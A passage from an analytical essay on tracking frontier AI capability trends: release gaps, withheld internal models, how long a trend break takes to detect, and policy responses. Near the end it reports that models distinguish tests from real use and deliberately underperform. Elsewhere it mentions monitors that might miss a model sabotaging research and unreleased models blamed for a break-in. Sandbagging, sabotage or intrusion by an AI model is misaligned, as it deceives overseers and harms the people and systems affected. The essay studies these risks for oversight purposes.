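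Joining consecutive releases with straight lines, instead of carrying each score forward unchanged, corrects this. In this example the yearly averages become 7.5 and 22.5, and the gain is 15 again. This method was one of four ways Epoch AI prepared data for its April 2026 study of whether AI progress had accelerated. Epoch AI also measured forecasting errors so that periods with many releases did not count more than others. The study's main conclusions held under all four methods, so the faster progress it found since 2024 is unlikely to be caused by more frequent releases.

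Interpolation can't correct the months since the latest release until the next model comes out, and those months matter most for warning. It also doesn't remove the effect of luck on scores. If a developer releases four equally able models and each score has a typical error of two points, the best of the four scores will be about two points too high on average. A developer that releases only one model doesn't get this advantage.

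### Fast releases and withheld models in 2026

Frequent releases give the public small steps only if each new model is slightly better than the last. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing company Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At the industry's rate of about 14 ECI points a year, a new model every two weeks or so should bring steps of about half a point, but the actual steps were less even. On Artificial Analysis's own index, which has a different scale, Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, and at first only selected users could try it. Neon, the last of the four, ranked third overall, and its main attraction was price.

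OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for that October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The public went straight from GPT-6 Astra in September to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At 14 points a year, that would be one step of about 2.3 points instead of two of about 1.2. Shelving a model therefore makes the step outsiders see only slightly larger when its replacement is weeks away.

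Anthropic held Mythos back for longer, and outsiders learned about it in stages. Staff had wide access to an early version from 24 February. The public learned of the model 30 days later, when a data leak led Anthropic to confirm that it was testing a model more capable than any it had released (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). Test scores came out on 7 April, 42 days after staff got wide access. The general public got Claude Fable 5, whose base model had the same pretraining loss as that of Mythos, in June, more than three months after staff got Mythos. An overseer deciding whether to prepare could have acted on the scores in April, but a business that wanted to see how the model would affect its own work had to wait for access.

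### How far behind the public was by December

Anthropic's chart of 4 December shows three models it had not released. 机器之心 reports their AECI scores along with those of the public models:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Status | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Released | 169.9 |
| August | Internal model | Unreleased | 175.8 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Released | 177.4 |
| September | Internal model | Unreleased | 181.8 |
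| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Released | 179.4 |
| November | Internal model | Unreleased | 186.3 |

One measure of the lag is the time since Anthropic first had an internal model as good as its best public one. If the August and September internal models are each dated to the middle of the month, a straight line between them reaches Fable 5.2's score in early September. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the lag at release was about two months. Fable 5.2 was still the best public Claude model when Kaplan published the chart, and the lag had by then grown to three months.

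The other way is to divide the gap in scores by the rate of progress. The strongest internal model was 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), a LessWrong thread, one reader estimated Anthropic's pace at two points a month, which makes the gap about three and a half months. At 15 points a year, the gap would be about five and a half months. The faster rate is more suitable here because the internal models gained 4.5 points between September and November.

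Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be wrong by a month. The same reader noticed that the system card for Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, gives 177.12 instead of 179.4, a difference of more than a month of progress. The chart also dates the internal models only by month, and it is unclear whether those dates mark the end of training or the first use by staff. OpenAI's gap looks similar, since the two losses it published for November are a little over two months apart at its recent rate of improvement.

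The 6.9 points are not evidence of a jump. Another reader in the thread calculated that a model continuing the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have scored 185 by mid-November, close to the internal model's 186.3. If Anthropic released the internal model, the public would see one of the year's larger steps, even though the company's own curve had been fairly smooth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would pause general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If internal progress continued at two points a month, each month of the pause would add about two points to the step the public eventually sees.

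Employees describe a larger gap than three months suggests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described the two companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. These accounts are anonymous and give no measurements, but the index may also miss a good deal. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. No one would have expected that from a seven-point lead on an index of ordinary benchmarks.

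### Releasing early or holding back

OpenAI has long argued for gradual deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it reasoned that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, experience its benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write regulations. It also expected to learn from each release and correct its mistakes while the stakes were still fairly low. More frequent releases also mean smaller changes for the public to adjust to. At 24 points a year, each new model is two points better if releases are monthly and twelve points better if they are half a year apart.

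The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants to make early release compulsory. Amodei had suggested a law requiring developers to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes adding a requirement that the model be in public use for at least 90 days of that time. He thinks this would help developers find alignment problems, alert governments, and prevent the leading company from gaining too much power in secret.

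Without such a rule, Patel expects the gap to widen. As research speeds up, the same delay in months will cover a bigger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance research, such as building filters and products and dealing with lawyers, and the leading company may decide that reaching superintelligence first is worth more than selling its current models. Anthropic's chart is weak evidence for a widening gap. The internal models' lead over the best public Claude grew from 4.4 points in September to 6.9 in November, but two observations can't establish a trend.

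Patel responds to the danger of misuse by arguing that a company shouldn't trust a model to build its successor if it can't make the model safe for the public, because the problems of public release are a subset of those a developer must solve before letting a model do AI research. This is only partly right. A monitor that can't catch a model helping to make a weapon probably can't be trusted to catch a model sabotaging research. But a public model also has to withstand thousands of strangers trying to trick it, while an internal model mostly works for staff who want it to behave. A company could therefore have good reason to use a model internally without releasing it.

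Mythos is the best example of a model held back from release. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 that a developer initially kept from the public entirely. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Mythos could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic therefore gave it to selected companies that could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. A delay of a few months helps a lot when defenders can use the time to fix the flaws.

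Withholding a model from release does much less to prevent dangers that come from the model itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Before giving staff wide access to the early version of Mythos, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's internal systems, the first time it had arranged such a review. Mowshowitz considers this potentially the most important decision of the release, since a badly misaligned model could do fatal harm from inside. Unreleased models have also caused harm outside the companies that built them. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models.

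Early release doesn't guarantee a useful warning, because each small step can look harmless, as OpenAI warned in 2025. In Anthropic's biology tests of Mythos 5.2, for example, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model probably didn't cross Anthropic's next biological threshold, but asks what result would have counted as crossing it and doubts that these tests will identify the decisive model in advance.

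As a compromise, Anthropic now releases one model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong filters on biology and cybersecurity, while only approved organisations can use Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It gives the public early experience of most of what the model can do, provided that the filters work. But independent researchers without approval still can't test the full model in biology and cybersecurity, where warning matters most.

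The case for holding back a model is therefore strong when the danger comes from its users and defenders can use the delay to prepare. It is weak when the danger comes from the model itself or from its use in AI research, because the company keeps using the model while outsiders know less about it.

### Informing outsiders without a release

A developer can tell outsiders how capable a model is without letting them use it. In August, Anthropic's risk report disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that was better than Mythos 5, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). This may or may not be the August model on Kaplan's chart, whose index score the public did not see until December. Publishing such scores every month, even for unreleased models, would cut the delay to a few weeks.

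Developers have a commercial reason to keep measurements of their models private. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted by Mowshowitz, acknowledged that the company's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Readers also have to take published scores on trust. The scores are harder to compare than they look because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

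Outside evaluators can check some of these claims. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even when METR assessed Anthropic, it did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. If Anthropic redacted evidence, METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether a conclusion depended on the missing material.

Even this limited access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure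 was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

On 5 November, METR published its view that some models might have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Those models dated from 15 July, 113 days earlier. Evaluators who work inside a company permanently could report sooner. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having such evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's and could test models before release.

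Current law does less. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model when they release it, so the reports come at the same intervals as the releases. The law also requires them to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, normally every three months. At two points a month, a model could gain six points between summaries. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

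Most of the Claude models released in 2026 may also fall outside these duties, because they took fewer than the 10²⁶ training operations at which SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act begin to apply. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. If better methods keep cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three or four a year, this tenfold reduction would make up for about two years of progress.

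## How long a change of trend takes to detect, and what that costs in warning

Even an overseer who tested every model on the day it finished training would need time to recognise that progress had changed pace. One high score can be luck or a one-off gain, so the overseer would have to wait for results from later models, and that wait would reduce the warning time.

### One danger level, four patterns

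Suppose the best model today scores 8 points below the level at which some ability becomes dangerous, on an index like the ECI, and the best score has been rising by 15 points a year. Suppose also that safeguards take three months to build, which is about as much notice as Anthropic gave before activating ASL-3.

| Pattern | Months until the danger level | Months to spare after building safeguards |
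|---|---|---|
| The old trend continues | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| The slope doubles today | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| The next release adds 8 points at once | None | −3 |
| The test is saturated | Unknown | Unknown |

On the old trend, the developer can spend more than three months gathering evidence before it has to start. If the slope doubles, the developer has about six days to gather evidence, and only if it learns of the change immediately. If one release adds all 8 points, a developer relying on the curve starts three months too late. On a saturated test, models score near the maximum whether they are 8 points below the danger level or already past it, and the flattening curve can easily look like a slowdown.

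The distance of 8 points would be a guess. If the true distance could be anywhere from 4 to 12 points, the old trend gives between 3.2 and 9.6 months of warning, and the low end is as short as the warning from a doubled slope over 8 points.

The developer also has to notice the change. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the error ranges for the highest-scoring models of late 2025 extend about three points below each estimate. As a rough rule, nobody can be confident that the trend has changed until the best score is that far above the old line:

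detection time = error ÷ (new slope − old slope)

| New slope, in points per year | Months until the danger level | Months until the change is visible | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | −0.5 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A larger speed-up is visible sooner, but it leaves no more time, because the models also reach the danger level sooner. A 50% speed-up is visible only after the models have reached that level, though it shortens the notice least, by about two months compared with the old trend. The developer does not get the three months it needs in any of these cases. This rule is crude because it ignores gaps between releases, which would lengthen the delay, and scores from several models, which would shorten it.

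### Simulated speed-ups

Ho and colleagues studied detection more carefully, using simulated data in which they knew when progress had sped up. A typical simulation had 600 models released at random dates over ten years, and 30 benchmarks that got harder at a constant rate. At the start of 2027, the models began improving two, four or eight times as fast. The researchers added random noise to the models' abilities, gave each model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks, and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%.

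They then estimated the abilities from the scores alone, as they had for real models. They fitted a line with one bend to the estimated abilities of the best models, and estimated the date of the bend as part of the fit. They counted a speed-up as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded a chosen multiple of the slope before it.

With moderate noise and all the models speeding up, the researchers detected a doubling within two to three months. In the example above, that would leave between 0.2 and 1.2 months before the danger level. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and an eightfold increase in it made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. To the researchers' surprise, the size of the speed-up made little difference, possibly because the method needs several new record-setting models before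 it can estimate a slope.

The method also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no speed-up, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the method caught nine out of ten of them, 100 periods would produce 9 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so only about one alarm in five would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, which seems right. Their simulations also included about 60 models a year from the whole industry. A single developer has far fewer, and the trend line Anthropic used to judge Mythos was based on eight.

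On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which abilities rose 1.95 times as fast. This did not count as a detection because the researchers had set the alarm threshold at 2. Adding scores from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. The near miss is partly due to the choice of threshold. If the rate of progress exactly doubles and the estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low, half of them will fall below 2. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but raise even more false alarms.

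The 2024 change in trend took much longer than two or three months to detect. METR suggested in March 2025, 11 months after the change, that progress might have sped up. Ho and colleagues published their result in December 2025, and Epoch AI's analysis of the index includes models released up to the middle of that month, so confirmation took about 20 months. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it. Someone who planned around the old trend for those 20 months would have underestimated capability by almost 12 points, or about a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

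Much of this delay was avoidable, because nobody was running such an index in 2024. Scores from that year were less certain, and the error ranges for the leading models extended about five points below the estimates. Even with that uncertainty, the rough rule gives a detection time of just under nine months. OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 came sooner than any of these signals, describing a new way of improving models only five months after the bend.

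### What one high score can't settle

Suppose a new model comes out two months after the last one and scores 6 points above a trend of 15 points a year. The best score may have jumped once, with the old slope continuing afterwards, or the slope may have risen to 51 points a year when the last model came out. Both explanations fit the new score exactly, but the gain over the next six months would be 7.5 points under the first and 25.5 under the second.

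The two predictions move apart by 3 points a month, so another model a month or two later could distinguish a jump from a steeper slope if those were the only possibilities. But both can also occur together. Two high scores are just enough to calculate the size of the jump and the new slope, so checking the answer takes a third model. If releases are two months apart, the third comes four months after the first. With a doubled slope, models would have passed the danger level by then.

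*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong thread, tests whether two lines fit METR's data better than one. A reader there raises a related objection, that two lines always fit better because the extra constant can at least remove the error on the last point. The usual remedy is to test the fit on later data, as Epoch AI did in its April 2026 study. But that study's main test measured errors over the following six months, which is almost all of the warning in the steady case. Waiting for later data to rule out a false trend break therefore uses up much of the warning that a real break would leave.

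Agreement between metrics gives only limited confirmation that a trend has changed. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success, but Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that both come from the same fitted curve, so a bend in one does not independently confirm a bend in the other. The ECI and METR's horizons are more independent of each other, but both rely heavily on programming and other work that a computer can check.

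The record can also start rising faster without any developer speeding up. Suppose the leading developer gains 10 points a year, and a rival five points behind gains 20. The rival takes the lead after six months, and from then on the record rises twice as fast. Todd describes something similar in AI companies' revenue. Total revenue growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026, largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a bigger share of the total. Anyone who plots each developer separately can predict this kind of acceleration.

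### Steady progress with sudden effects

A common argument holds that a trend can have sudden effects even if it stays perfectly steady. Zhao's *Step changes from steady progress* uses horses and chess as its main examples. Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years, and then 90% of horses disappeared within a generation. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years, and grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against them to losing 90% in a decade.

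The chess figures don't fit together. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the share of points the stronger player will score, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 400 × log₁₀(9), or about 382 points. For the grandmaster's expected score to fall from 90% to 10%, the rating difference has to change by about 760 points, from 382 ahead to 382 behind, which takes some 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years, the grandmaster would still score about 34%.

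The steady rise is well documented, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from games between programs, so progress against people may have been faster or slower than 50 points a year.

Fifteen years is not very sudden, but the argument is partly right, because the change is much faster when the outcome depends on many games together. Suppose the two sides play a match of 25 games with no draws. A player who wins only about 62% of games on average has a 90% chance of winning the match, and winning at that rate takes a lead of about 88 points. The program therefore goes from a 10% to a 90% chance of winning the match with a gain of about 176 points, or three and a half years of progress. If a dangerous outcome depends on an AI system doing better than its human opponents over a long series of encounters, that outcome could become likely quite quickly while the system's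 ability rises at a constant rate.

Zhao is also right about the mistake people make while a program is slowly catching up with human players. They watch the results of games instead of the ratings. When a program wins one game in a hundred, years of improvement barely change the results, so the human side seems to have plenty of time. Anyone following the ratings when the program was 382 points behind could have predicted that it would draw level in seven or eight years.

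People can therefore get good warning of sudden effects from steady progress if they measure the underlying ability and know what level matters. Chess players had both kinds of information, because people and programs could play each other and the point of equality was obvious. For an ability like running a cyberattack against active defenders, overseers may measure progress fairly well and still not know at what level the danger begins.

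The horse example supports the argument better, because a buyer can switch completely once a machine becomes slightly cheaper. Engines improved by 20% a decade, which is only 44% in 20 years. But the switch also depended on cars, tractors and roads, so engine quality alone would have been a poor guide to when it would happen.

### Ways to buy notice

The most direct way to detect a change sooner is to reduce the error in the scores. In the doubled-slope example, halving the error from 3 points to 1.5 would make the change visible after 1.2 months instead of 2.4, leaving two months of warning instead of 0.8. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, reducing noise helped somewhat less than this calculation implies, but still more than anything else they varied. Developers could reduce the error by testing more models on the same benchmarks under the same conditions.

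Better measurement doesn't help with a jump, so a developer also has to set its tests well below the danger level. The necessary distance is roughly:

distance = fastest plausible slope × preparation time + largest plausible jump

If the slope is 30 points a year, preparation takes three months, and a jump adds 5.8 points, as Anthropic measured for Mythos, the distance is 7.5 + 5.8, or 13.3 points. A model in the example above is already within that distance. If progress then stays at 15 points a year, preparing for the faster trend means the safeguards will be ready more than seven months before anyone needs them.

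The test also has to target an early enough stage of the danger. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. A developer that tests only for full automation could miss much of that acceleration.

Scoring the parts of a task separately can reveal progress toward an ability that no model yet has. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete most steps of the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. It was released two months before Anthropic announced the first model to finish the attack. On FrontierMath, the share of problems that any model had ever solved was a month or two ahead of the best single model's share. Both signs were real, but people recognised their value mostly in hindsight. Howe's experiments are better evidence because they also counted false alarms, although they used very small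 models. The best rule in those experiments required two signs together.

A developer who registers a forecast before training can't be accused of choosing the trend line after seeing the results, as someone fitting a curve can. If the new model then scores 6 points above the forecast, that result can show at once that the forecasting method has failed, though one model isn't enough to tell a jump from a new slope. OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 show that such forecasts can be accurate, at least for problems that small models sometimes solve. But they give outsiders notice only if the developer publishes them before the results.

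Testing during training can also split an apparent jump into several smaller steps. If a model gains 8 points over the last two months of its training, a developer that tests it every two weeks will see about four steps of 2 points. The developer still gets less than three months of warning, but it can pause the run or delay using the model, whereas an outsider sees only the finished model.

All of these methods assume that test scores reflect what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have deliberately underperformed. A low score on an early subtask would then be falsely reassuring. The report also finds little evidence about how well current risk management works in practice, partly because few organisations report incidents.

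### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice facing governments an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society exposed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions sudden leaps in capability as a case where waiting could make the risk impossible to reduce.

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) makes the best case for patience. Rinehart borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where a company that can delay an investment benefits from keeping the choice open because it may learn more in the meantime. Similarly, a government that delays a rule can still pass it later, and may by then know what the rule should cover. Rinehart adds that the United States already has hundreds of regulations, standards and other documents that apply to AI, so these would still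 apply while the government waits to pass a new law.

Early rules can target the wrong danger. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) gives the example of authorities who worried that train passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour but neglected exploding boilers. The article still argues against simply waiting, which it compares to letting pollution run its course.

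In the steady pattern, the developer can wait 3.4 months before adding safeguards and lose nothing. If the slope doubles, it can wait only six days, and if the next release brings a large enough jump, there may be no time left to wait. The developer doesn't know which pattern it is in. Suppose that being caught without safeguards would do as much harm as 100 months of running them would cost. Waiting 3.4 months saves 3.4 months of running costs, so it makes sense only if the chance that safeguards will be needed during the wait is below 3.4%. By the same calculation, waiting makes sense much more often for a far more expensive measure, such as halting development.

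The dilemma is also less severe for rules whose purpose is to produce evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that these rules should come first, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to publish it. Demanding proof of harm before requiring disclosure could therefore prevent anyone from getting the proof. They also warn against taking comfort in a good record, since the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Their argument is strong for reporting and testing requirements, but it doesn't show which restrictions a government should impose once it has the evidence.

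Rinehart has written that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", and so might accept part of this. The remaining disagreement is mostly about cost and who should make the rules. Rinehart opposes rushed state laws and thinks the federal government should handle speculative risks.

Governments have another reason not to wait for a clear trend break. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. At 15 points a year, models gain 30 points in two years, almost four times the distance in the example. No pattern in the table leaves time to write a law after the warning, so the law would have to specify in advance what happens when a model reaches a given level.

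Such a rule can still fail if it depends on the wrong kind of evidence. The 2025 edition of the international report distinguishes between two kinds of framework. The first requires action when new evidence of risk appears, and the second requires developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If the test is saturated, the first kind might never take effect, because a high score no longer shows how close the danger is. The second kind would still apply, but it would also hold back harmless models whenever developers lacked a test good enough to show they were safe.
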